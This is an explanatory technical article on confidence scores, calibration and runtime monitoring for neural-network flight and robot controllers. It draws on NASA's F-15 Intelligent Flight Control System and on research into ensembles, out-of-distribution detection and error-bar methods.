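# Confidence and self-assessment scores for neural network controllers in safety-critical systems

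## Learned controllers and the scores attached to them

A learned controller is a neural network whose output is a command, or a correction to a command, sent to a physical system such as an aircraft, a car or a robot. The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from data. A confidence score is any number that accompanies the controller's output and indicates how much people or other software should trust it. Engineers want such scores because a network produces a command for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the command itself doesn't show whether the input was familiar.

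### The feedback loop

Most controllers, learned or not, work inside a feedback loop. In a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller subtracts one from the other and opens or closes the throttle to shrink the difference. A moment later it measures again. The most widely used design, the PID controller, computes its command *u* from the error *e* in three parts:

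*u* = K_P · *e* + K_I · (the sum of past errors) + K_D · (the rate at which *e* is changing)

Engineers call the three constants gains. Gains that are too large make the controller over-correct and the system oscillate, while gains that are too small make it respond sluggishly. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that engineers have well-understood methods for calculating which values are stable when the gains are fixed.

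The controller operates in a closed loop, so its outputs change the inputs it receives next. If it steers an aircraft slightly wrong, its inputs a fraction of a second later come from an aircraft that is slightly out of position, whereas a network that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next.

### Frozen and adapting networks

A frozen network stops learning before it enters service. Its weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. An adapting network keeps changing its weights in operation, usually by a rule of the form "new weight = old weight + learning gain × learning error".

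NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes a neural network that learned from wind-tunnel data how an aircraft responds to its control surfaces and then stayed "fixed throughout the flight". That network flew 15 times in 1999. A second, adapting network on the same aircraft was to track the differences between the first network's stored values and the aircraft's actual behavior.

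Gain scheduling is an older technique that adjusts a controller without any learning. Before flight, engineers work out a set of gains for each combination of conditions such as airspeed and altitude, and the flight computer then selects the right set. Engineers can test each set separately. The method suits conditions that someone has foreseen, and Jacklin and colleagues advise against a learning system where a simpler one would do. Damage is harder to handle this way because nobody can list in advance every way an aircraft might break.

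### NASA's F-15 as the main example

The Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15 at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. It was designed to help a pilot keep control and land after a major failure or battle damage. The first generation of the system estimated how the aircraft's characteristics had changed and passed the estimates to the controller. The second generation, which is the relevant one here, flew in 2006, and its neural network responded directly to control errors. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, calls the first approach indirect and the second direct, but the 2002 fact sheet uses these labels inconsistently.

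The signal starts with the pilot's stick. A reference model converts the stick movement into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft would make in response. A dynamic inverse model then works backwards from the desired motion to the control surfaces. It rests on a simplified description of the aircraft,

ẋ = A*x* + B*u*

where *x* is the aircraft's state (how fast it is rotating, for instance), ẋ is the rate at which that state changes, and *u* is the set of surface positions. A describes how the aircraft moves of its own accord and B how strongly each surface moves it. Solving for *u* gives the surface positions that should produce a commanded acceleration ẋ_c:

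*u* = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − A*x*)

Because the description is simplified, a PID compensator corrects the remaining error. The neural network supplies a further correction to the commanded acceleration before the inversion. Software limits on that correction protected the aircraft from a runaway network.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three networks that were tiny by present standards, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, with 7, 6 and 10 weights. Each network computed a weighted sum of its inputs. The learning rule changed each weight 80 times a second in proportion to the control error multiplied by that weight's input, with a damping term to limit growth. The networks learned only from errors outside a dead zone, which the engineers set at 120 percent of the errors they saw when flying a healthy aircraft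 fairly hard in the simulator.

A jammed surface shows how the mechanism works. The F-15's stabilators, the moving surfaces at the tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. When the left one freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft, since only the right side of the tail moves. The inverse model's B still describes two working stabilators, so the aircraft's motion departs from the reference model, the error leaves the dead zone, and the weights begin to change. The network doesn't need any information about which surface has failed. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues give an example in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. With the left stabilator stuck four degrees from its normal position, the right one moved a further three degrees to hold the nose level, and each aileron moved more than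 five and a half degrees to stop the roll.

The adaptation did not reliably help. Test pilots rated how easily the aircraft flew on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 worst. For precise formation flying with a jammed stabilator, Burken and colleagues report an average of 4 without adaptation, 5 with it, and 3 after a redesign, though they caution that a definitive rating would need more data. One pilot rated sideways control 7 with the original network on, after experiencing a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and amplify each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attributed the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected it, but that network did not adapt because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone.

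### Why testing beforehand was not enough

At that time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified flight software under a standard called DO-178B. Certification assumes that software behaves in service as it did under test, but an adapting network's weights can change during a flight.

Jacklin and colleagues accept that adaptive software will do the same thing every time if it has the same inputs and starting conditions. But no two flights supply the same inputs, and the starting conditions can vary because a pilot may switch the system on, or the computer may restart it, in mid-air. They attribute the main problem to three properties of the learning itself rather than to randomness.

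- Convergence. Many learning rules move the weights downhill towards a smaller error and stop at the nearest low point, which need not be the lowest. Where they stop depends on where they started. Learning can also stall once control is good: the error signal fades, sensor noise is most of what remains, and the algorithm starts fitting the noise.
- Speed. A network that helps to fly a damaged aircraft must learn something useful within a few seconds. No general method guarantees that it will, short of assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics.
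- Stability. A higher learning gain speeds up learning but can make the weights, and then the control surfaces, swing back and forth.

A Lyapunov analysis can prove that the controller's errors stay within some bound by showing that a quantity resembling the system's energy never grows. It does not establish how quickly the errors come within that bound. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, adds that the proof depends on a model of the aircraft, so it may not hold after damage changes the aircraft.

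Simulation covers another part, until there are too many cases to simulate. Ten parameters with five values each make nearly ten million combinations, and certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flight tests of a different failure, in which engineers deliberately made the F-15 less stable by altering the signal to its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones. In one severe setting, adaptation raised the phase margin, a measure of how much extra lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 degrees to 46. The higher figure applied only to the weights at that moment, and they had not settled. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights moved again, one of them as far as its limit, and the new values reduced the margin at high frequencies.

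Jacklin argued that DO-178B offers no measure of whether a test plan is adequate for a learning system, although he reported that some developers thought existing assurance methods could satisfy all of the standard's guidelines. He added that there was no precedent, since as of 2008 the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controllers except gain-scheduled ones. He thought developers could either narrow the controller's job until they could test it properly, or deploy it with tools that assess it continuously in flight.

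The live score comes from the second option. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann attached an error bar to the F-15 network's correction signal, and in simulation the bar widened sharply when a control surface jammed. A score is also useful for frozen networks because, although their weights don't change, they still encounter more situations than anyone can test.

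### Four terms for what a score describes

"Confidence" is used for different quantities, which causes much confusion. Here, "confidence score" is the general term, and the other three terms are narrower.

| Term | What it describes | Everyday example | On a damaged F-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How far to trust the controller's output, on any scale, whether or not it is a probability | A passer-by gives directions and adds "eight out of ten sure" | Any of the quantities below, expressed as a number |
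| Health score | The state of the network or its learning process, as opposed to one output | A car's engine-temperature gauge | Whether the weights have settled |
| Competence score | The chance that the whole task will end successfully or safely | A walker's estimate of the chance of getting off the mountain before dark | The chance of a safe landing |
| Predictive uncertainty | A probability distribution or interval for the quantity the network predicts | A forecast of 18 to 22 degrees for tomorrow afternoon | A range for the correction the aircraft needs |

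These quantities can disagree. During the roll oscillation described above, the roll network's weights hardly changed, so a health score based only on those changes would have been reassuring while the pilot was struggling. In the destabilised flights, the weights kept changing even though the aircraft was more stable than it would have been without them.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Tossing a bent coin involves both. Before the first toss, nobody knows how often the coin lands heads. A thousand tosses will largely settle that, but the result of the next toss will still be uncertain.

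In the F-15, a network with two seconds of data from flight with a jammed stabilator has high epistemic uncertainty about how the aircraft now responds, and further manoeuvring can reduce it. Uncertainty from gusts and sensor noise is aleatoric. A single total does not distinguish the two, although they call for different responses. High epistemic uncertainty suggests that the controller is in unfamiliar conditions, and calls for more training data or, in flight, for handing over to a simpler controller. High aleatoric uncertainty may be normal for the conditions, and the usual remedy is a wider safety margin or a better sensor.

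### What calibration means

A score is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies on a specified population of cases. If the score is 0.9 on 100 occasions, about 90 of them should go well. The number varies by chance, but for a perfectly calibrated score and independent occasions, it will usually be between 84 and 96. Similarly, a 95 percent error bar should contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

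Calibration depends on the stated population. A score that matches the observed frequencies on flights of undamaged aircraft may be badly wrong on flights of damaged ones, which are the flights people want it for. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If nine flights in ten go well, a display that always reads 0.9 is calibrated but gives no warning of the tenth. A health score on an arbitrary scale has no calibration until someone works out what probability each reading corresponds to. Measures of calibration error quantify the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

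### The order of the work

Someone who has to build a confidence score, or to judge one, faces a series of decisions, each of which constrains the next.

1. Choose the target: the event or quantity that the score should predict, and how far ahead.
2. Compute the score from what is available in operation, within the time the control loop allows.
3. Calibrate it on cases that resemble those in service, and set the threshold for an alarm.
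4. Connect the alarm to a response, such as a fallback controller, which is a simpler and better understood controller that takes over.
5. Test the score and the response together in the closed loop, counting both false alarms and missed failures.
6. Present the evidence to whoever must approve the system, including the conditions under which it holds.

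## Deciding what the score should predict

A score of 0.8 on a damaged F-15 means little until someone states which event it predicts. Designers usually choose among five events. For each, a designer needs to know what would make the score wrong and whether anyone could discover the error afterwards, since otherwise nobody can calibrate or test the score.

### Five events

- The command is close to the right one. The score is wrong if it is high and the command misses by more than a stated tolerance, or if it is low and the command was fine. Checking this takes a record of the right command. Recordings of human drivers supply one for a steering network, but in operation there is usually none. F-15 engineers could measure how far the aircraft strayed from the reference model, yet that error came from the whole loop and not only from the network's correction.
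- The input resembles the training data. The score is wrong if it passes an input from a different source or rejects one from the same source. Even with the input on file this can be impossible to settle, because resemblance has no sharp boundary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy at naming the objects in them fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38. Nothing in those numbers marks the step at which the photographs stopped resembling the training set.
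- The learning process is stable. This applies only to adapting networks. The score is wrong if the weights run away or swing back and forth after a good reading. A recorder that stores the weights is enough to check it, provided that someone fixed beforehand how much movement counts as unstable.
- The task will end safely. One crash after a score of 0.9 proves little, so the check needs many rollouts (complete runs of the controlled system), a definition of success and a time limit. The outcome is plain at the end of a rollout unless a fallback controller took over, in which case nobody learns how the run would have ended. Developers therefore have to gather some of their evidence with the fallback switched off, usually in simulation.
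- The assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. The score is wrong if it indicates that the proof's model of the aircraft still fits when it doesn't. One odd movement could be chance, but evidence builds up over a run, which is how Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, monitor a proof's assumptions in operation.

### Cases in which the events come apart

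Suppose a faulty sensor recorded every steering angle in a training set two degrees too far to the left. Ten networks trained on those recordings will reproduce the offset. If their outputs differ by only a tenth of a degree, a score based on their disagreement will indicate high confidence even though every command is two degrees off. Testing on held-out recordings from the same car won't reveal the fault, because they contain the same offset.

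The reason is visible in the standard breakdown of a network's expected squared error:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many trained networks, and variance is the scatter of the networks around that average. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same job, and disagreement among them can reveal only variance. In the steering example, bias contributes 4 to the squared error and variance contributes about 0.01.

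Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrated this in *Position*, using an artificial curve with a region that was hard to learn and almost free of noise. Training settings that discourage complicated fits made the networks' predictions too smooth, so the whole ensemble missed the true values in that region while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The error was counted in the aleatoric estimate instead. An engineer who trusted these estimates would widen the safety margin or buy a better sensor, when the remedy was to train the networks differently.

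Driving data contain biases of this kind even when every sensor works. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in networks that imitate human drivers. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) identifies a more severe version in networks that learn a correction to another controller's command. The training target is the operator's command minus the base command. Because the base command is also an input, the network can reproduce part of the target by copying it, and more data doesn't remove that shortcut.

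Networks that learn a shortcut don't always agree, however. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into groups, and coloured the training images so that colour revealed the group. When shown a digit that was absent from training, the networks mostly gave conflicting answers with near-total confidence, which a disagreement score would catch. When the clue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again as training continued. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph neural networks made near-identical predictions, even where a change in the inputs had increased their errors. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the networks are right until someone has measured how often they are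 wrong together. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures this by comparing every pair of networks on every test case and finding the share of comparisons in which the two agree and are both wrong. For steering angles, agreement would have to mean that the two outputs are within a set tolerance of each other.

The opposite mistake is to treat variety in a network's actions as a sign of danger. A robot might learn from people walking round a post, with half of them passing 0.5 metres to its left and the others 0.5 metres to its right. Actions sampled from the robot's network would then have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, although both actions are safe and only their average would send the robot into the post. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure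 entropy, which is low when the sampled actions cluster tightly around a few options, even if those options are far apart.

Action entropy and input unfamiliarity both sometimes rise in runs that succeed. Römer and colleagues tested the two signals on five robot tasks, some of them deliberately altered. With one way of setting thresholds, an alarm on either signal caught every failure but also went off in 95 percent of successful runs. Requiring both signals caught 91 percent of failures and reduced false alarms to 35 percent of successful runs. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the time window length and threshold type using results on the same tasks. The difference is still large enough to show that neither signal alone means the task is failing.

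Image recognition shows most clearly that a familiar input and a correct output are different things. In the brightening experiment, the network still recognised a cat in a heavily bleached photograph but misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and ran it on 27 datasets with two networks each. Such a detector is most useful when the unfamiliar images show kinds of object that the network has never learned, so every answer the network gives about them is wrong. Even then, the detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of the network's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. It did worse with blurred or brightened images and with images altered by an attacker.

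Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure the network's uncertainty, which can be high on a familiar but ambiguous input. Others measure distance in the network's internal features, which can be large for a harmless reason. Larger networks and more data did not fix this problem.

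Command accuracy is also an unreliable guide to safety. A steady steering error of one degree can hold a car near the edge of its lane, while errors of two degrees that alternate from left to right many times a second largely cancel, even though their average squared error is four times as large. In simulated city driving, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a weak correlation between a network's prediction error on recorded data and how well it drove, and some very accurate networks drove disastrously. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found that large errors on recorded data always led to severe safety violations in the closed loop, but many violations occurred without them. A score for command error may therefore help identify unsafe controllers but give little assurance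 that a controller is safe.

As the F-15's roll network showed, stable learning doesn't guarantee good control. Its weights barely moved while the pilot fought an oscillation. A proof's assumptions can also fail without the controller failing. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same amount a quarter of the time, so it gains 0.005 per step on average. The proof that it will arrive assumes at least that rate of progress. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 0.4, average progress falls to 0.002 and the assumption is false, but the robot still approaches the target on average.

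### Ranking situations and stating probabilities

Once calibrated, predictive uncertainty amounts to a testable claim about a named quantity. "On dry motorways, the angle a human driver would choose lies within this interval 95 percent of the time" names the quantity, the population and the frequency, and anyone with recordings can count. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give an equally explicit definition for a network's failures:

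probability of failure = the sum, over all inputs *x*, of O(*x*) × (1 if the network is wrong on *x*, otherwise 0)

O(*x*) is the probability that the network receives input *x* in service. For a network whose outputs are either right or wrong, this equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

Many confidence scores only rank situations from more to less trustworthy, and a threshold then divides them. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures how much steering networks disagree and raises an alarm when the disagreement is unusually high compared with normal driving. Twice as much disagreement doesn't mean that a crash is twice as likely. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses three verdicts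 instead of a continuous scale. Its monitor stores the ranges of a network's internal values on inputs the network classified correctly, and separately on those it got wrong. The monitor accepts a new input whose values fall only in the correct ranges, marks one whose values fall in both as uncertain, and rejects the rest.

A switch may only need a score that ranks cases by how likely the network is to be right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies networks that answer when a score exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstain. If a network is right on 90 percent of cases and its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it can answer 90 percent of cases without error. If it has to answer 95 percent, it will be right on 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7 percent, of them. Real scores fall short of this limit, partly because they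 rank some wrong answers above right ones. Recalibration usually can't fix this because it usually keeps the order the same. For example, if it turns scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81, adjusting the threshold to match accepts the same cases as before. Better abstention requires a score that contains new information about which cases the network gets wrong.

A ranking also takes little data to put into use. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds from 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real-world task, without any examples of failure. Two of their three methods for setting the threshold put an upper bound on the rate of false alarms, meaning alarms on runs that would have succeeded, as long as new runs resemble the earlier ones. This bound can be tested even though the score isn't a probability. Neither method bounds the rate of missed failures, because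 successful runs contain no information about them.

Some real systems behave like the display that always reads 0.9, which is calibrated but useless for ranking. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), AI systems acting in a physical setting judged their own progress and gave a confidence for each judgement. One system, told to mop up a stain, reported progress with 99 percent confidence when it picked up the mop. A step later it dropped the mop and reported no change, again with 99 percent confidence. Another set of scores in the same evaluation had a calibration error of only 0.03 percent, because they were all nearly equal and their average happened to match the share of correct judgements.

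Where a probability earns its extra cost is in decisions that change. Let *p* be the chance of failure if the learned controller continues, *q* the chance of failure under the fallback, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of an interruption. Handing over is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption and *q* is 0.0005, the vehicle should hand over once *p* exceeds 0.0015. Near a school, where a failure might count as ten times worse, the threshold drops to 0.0006, and the score needs no new calibration if it already covers those streets. If the score were only a ranking, its designer would have to work out again which reading should trigger a handover.

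Designers can also combine a probability with other evidence. A failure probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. If a separate vibration sensor gives a warning that is 20 times as common in runs that fail as in runs that don't, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. This calculation is valid only if the two sources don't err for the same reasons. Small probabilities are also hard to verify, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For a vehicle with one fallback and fixed consequences for each type of error, a score that ranks risk well and has a tested threshold is often easier to justify than a probability.

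### Monitors of conditions, data and the model

A runtime monitor is a component that observes the controller in operation and can raise an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three categories by the problem each should detect and the signals it may use.

An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions specified for it. For an automatic landing system, these might include the aircraft's distance from the runway and its roll angle. The monitor can use sensors that the network doesn't use, and it usually consists of explicit rules that engineers can verify with ordinary methods.

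A monitor of the training distribution looks for inputs that are within the permitted conditions but unlike the training data, perhaps because nobody collected enough examples. Dario and colleagues let it examine the input and information about the input, such as an image's brightness, but nothing that the network has computed. An odd value inside the network could come from a strange input or from the network mishandling an ordinary one, and an alarm based on that value would not show which.

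The remaining category is monitors of model scope, a term from Guérin and colleagues for the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. These monitors examine the network's internal values or outputs for signs of error. They include ensembles and many methods that their inventors called out-of-distribution detectors. They should be judged by how many of the network's errors they catch, whether or not the inputs were unusual. Dario and colleagues call the scope "purely theoretical" because finding its boundary would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. In a runway-detection experiment, they found the three categories largely complementary.

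The scheme is helpful mainly because it stops developers from presenting a familiarity check as an error check. It suits controllers less well than perception. A runway has one correct position in an image, but a robot can pass a post on either side, so a "correct" command has to be defined as one within a tolerance of some acceptable command, or defined by what happens next. The scheme has no separate category for stable learning, the outcome of the task or the assumptions of a proof, although a domain monitor will often check some of those assumptions.

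The vocabulary isn't settled either. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out-of-model-scope" for an image in which the network has failed to find enough task-relevant features, such as runway edges. They point out that this can happen even when the image satisfies every operating condition and produces no disagreement in an ensemble. They also count ensemble comparison as out-of-distribution detection, which Dario and colleagues do not. Readers of a monitor's specification should therefore check which event in the table below the developers tested, rather than rely on the label.

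| Target | Typical method | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command is close to the right one | Error bar on the output, or disagreement within an ensemble | Errors that all the networks share; it may also mistake a choice between good options for doubt | Compare with commands from an independent source, and count how often pairs of networks are wrong together |
| The input resembles the training data | Distance from the training inputs, or limits on properties such as brightness | Errors on familiar inputs; it also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well | Count the network's errors that it catches, as well as the unfamiliar inputs |
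| The learning process is stable | Size and speed of weight changes | Weights that have settled on poor values, or that never adapted | Compare recorded weights with limits fixed in advance |
| The task will end safely | Score computed from recent inputs and actions, with a threshold set on successful rollouts | Failures that begin too suddenly, or that look like success until late | Run complete rollouts with the fallback switched off |
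| The assumptions behind a safety proof still hold | Statistical comparison of observed motion with the proof's model | Hazards that the proof never covered; it also raises alarms when the system is still safe | Alter the simulated dynamics by known amounts and record when the alarm comes |

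## Scoring a network that keeps learning in operation

An adapting network may have different weights a second later, so its score has to keep up with the learning.

Two groups built such scores for the F-15. Engineers at NASA Ames Research Center calculated an error bar for the correction signal from the second-generation network. Researchers at West Virginia University worked mainly on the adapting network of the first-generation system, monitoring its input data, its learning progress and the reliability of its outputs.

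### An error bar from uncertain weights

NASA's Confidence Tool runs beside the network and calculates an error bar for the network's output. It uses a Bayesian method, treating each weight as a range of plausible values, narrowing the ranges as data arrive, and calculating how uncertain the output remains.

The calculation is short for a network that is linear in its weights, as the second-generation F-15 network was. Engineers call it a Sigma-Pi network because it multiplies transformed inputs together (pi stands for a product) and then adds up the products with a weight on each (sigma stands for a sum). If the vector φ lists the products and *w* lists the weights, the output is

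*y* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … = *w*ᵀφ

The inputs determine φ, the basis vector, exactly, so all the doubt is in the weights. A covariance matrix Σ records that doubt. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, and its other entries show how errors in pairs of weights go together. If measurements of *y* also contain noise with variance σ², then

variance = φᵀΣφ + σ²

Suppose φ is (1, 2), the weight errors are uncorrelated with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and the noise variance is 0.01. The weights contribute 1² × 0.04 + 2² × 0.01 = 0.08. Adding the noise variance gives a total of 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent band extends 1.96 standard deviations either side, or about ±0.59.

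That band is for a single new observation. Without the noise term, the standard deviation is √0.08, or 0.28, and the band is ±0.55. This narrower band is for the fitted function, the average value that the network is trying to learn. The two bands are close here, but enough data will shrink the function band almost to zero, while the observation band can't become narrower than ±0.20. The weight term is epistemic uncertainty and the noise term is aleatoric. An engineer needs the function band to judge whether the network has finished learning, and the observation band to count how often measurements fall inside it.

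The off-diagonal entries matter too. If errors in the two weights tend to offset each other, with a covariance of −0.015, the weights contribute only 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. A tool that stored only the two variances would make the function band twice as wide as it should be.

### Why the band can narrow around a wrong fit

If the noise settings are fixed, the standard Bayesian update after each observation is

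*k* = Σφ / (φᵀΣφ + σ²)

new *w* = *w* + *k* × error

new Σ = Σ − *k*φᵀΣ

The error, which is the gap between the observed value and the network's prediction, changes the weights but doesn't appear in the update for Σ. In the example above, one observation at the same input reduces the function variance from 0.08 to about 0.009 and the function band from ±0.55 to ±0.18. The band narrows by this amount whether the prediction was exact or off by 4, which is more than 13 standard deviations.

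For example, suppose a network can represent only a constant, and the true value switches between +1 and −1. After 100 observations with the same noise setting, the network's estimate is close to 0, with a function band of ±0.02 and an observation band of ±0.20. Every observation falls outside both bands. The squared error divided by the predicted variance should average about 1, but here it averages about 100. The problem is not visible from the band widths alone, so anyone who uses this kind of error bar should also check that ratio.

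Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the Confidence Tool "cannot distinguish between local and global learning solutions". It can report a small variance when the weights have settled at a local minimum of the error that isn't the lowest one. This mainly affects networks with a hidden layer, which are among those the tool handles. A network that is linear in its weights and learns by minimising squared error has no such inferior minima. The greater danger there is that even the best fit is poor, as in the case of the constant.

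### What the simulated F-15 tests showed

Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in three Simulink simulations. In each, the pilot gave a command 1.5 seconds after the start. On the healthy aircraft, the network produced a small correction, and the band widened and then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the same moment as the command, at a different angle each time. The corrections were larger and the bands much wider. One of the failures left the aircraft close to its stability limit, and in that run the correction oscillated strongly inside a very wide band.

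Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a flight at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 in NASA Dryden's F-15 cockpit simulator. The band was narrow until a canard failed. At about that time the pilot began a series of doublets, moving the stick one way and then the other, and the band widened substantially. It was much narrower during later doublets, although the network was still adapting. Gupta and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a clear sign that the network was learning to handle the failure.

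The plots don't show why the band widened. A failed surface increases the network's errors, but it also makes the aircraft move differently, which changes φ. A larger φ widens the band even if Σ stays the same. The band also widened on the healthy aircraft, which suggests that the pilot's command alone can cause some of the widening. In the canard test, the failure and the doublets happened at almost the same time.

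The tool's settings also suggest that the band's width doesn't depend directly on the errors. According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool needs only two tuning parameters, which engineers calculate beforehand from what they know about process noise (random changes in the system itself) and measurement noise. In a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method with the same two settings, process noise adds a fixed amount to Σ at every step, regardless of the errors. However, none of the three papers gives the tool's formula for updating Σ, so the update may also depend on the errors. An engineer could check by replaying the same recorded inputs with two different sets of errors. If the band is the same both times, the inputs alone determine its width.

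The tests also do not show that the band is calibrated. Gupta and Schumann call it a 95 percent band but do not report how often it contained the actual value. Even in a simulation, measuring this would require separately working out which correction the damaged aircraft needed.

Even an accurate band would not show how well the aircraft flew. Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple model to the aircraft's pitch response and compared the healthy aircraft with a damaged one whose network had finished learning. The damaged aircraft had a natural frequency, a measure of how quickly it responds, of 2.0 radians per second and a delay of 0.026 seconds, compared with 2.9 and 0.005 for the healthy one. In other runs they changed the strength and direction of the canards' response. The network clearly reduced the disturbance when the canards moved the wrong way, but made essentially no difference when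 they moved too far in the right direction.

Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the tool's output as a signal to stop and start adaptation. Stopping adaptation whenever the band is wide would halt it just after a failure, when it is most needed. They also suggest that a modified version of the tool could guarantee a maximum error for certification. The tool would have to change substantially, because a 95 percent band allows one value in 20 to fall outside it and sets no limit on how far. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues plan to pass information from their tools to the pilot on the F-15, and to automatic planning software on aircraft without a pilot.

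### The validity index

The validity index calculates its error bar from the network's past errors on inputs near the current one. *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) introduced it for a radial basis function network, whose units each respond to one region of the input space. Their patent, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, details the calculation, which has six steps.

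1. Sort the training inputs into clusters and place a unit at the centre of each. Unit *h* has an activation *a_h*(*x*) that is 1 when input *x* is at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve.
2. Fit the weights that turn activations into outputs. Then find the error *E_k* on each training example *k*, using a network trained without that example.
3. Count the examples near each unit, letting each one count in proportion to its activation: *n_h* = Σ_k *a_h*(*x_k*). Divide by the volume *V_h* that the unit covers and by the total number of examples *K* to get the unit's data density, ρ_h = *n_h* / (*K* × *V_h*).
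4. For a new input, average the densities of the units that respond to it:

   ρ(*x*) = Σ_h *a_h*ρ_h / (Σ_h *a_h* + 1 − the largest *a_h*)

5. Estimate the error variance near each unit as a weighted average of the squared errors. Apart from any correction for small samples, this is *s_h*² = Σ_k *a_h*(*x_k*)*E_k*² / *n_h*.
6. Convert *s_h* into a 95 percent limit *CL_h*, making it wider where *n_h* is small, and average the limits for the new input:

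   *CL*(*x*) = Σ_h *a_hCL_h* / Σ_h *a_h*

For example, two units might have densities of 0.8 and 0.4, on a scale where the highest density is 1, and error limits of 0.1 and 0.3. An input near the first unit might produce activations of 0.9 and 0.3. Its density is 0.84/1.3, or 0.65, and its error limit is 0.18/1.2, or 0.15. If the input moves far from both units and the activations drop to 0.03 and 0.01, the density falls to 0.03, but the error limit is still 0.15.

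The error limit alone is misleading where the network has no data, because far from every unit it approaches the limit of the nearest one, which may be small. The term "1 − the largest *a_h*" makes the density fall there, and a low density means that no data support the error limit. A display that shows only the error bar would omit the density, which is the more important half of the index.

However, the index responds to a poor fit, unlike the Bayesian band with fixed noise settings. For the value that jumps between +1 and −1, the errors on held-out examples would be about 1, and the 95 percent limit for a new observation would be about ±2.

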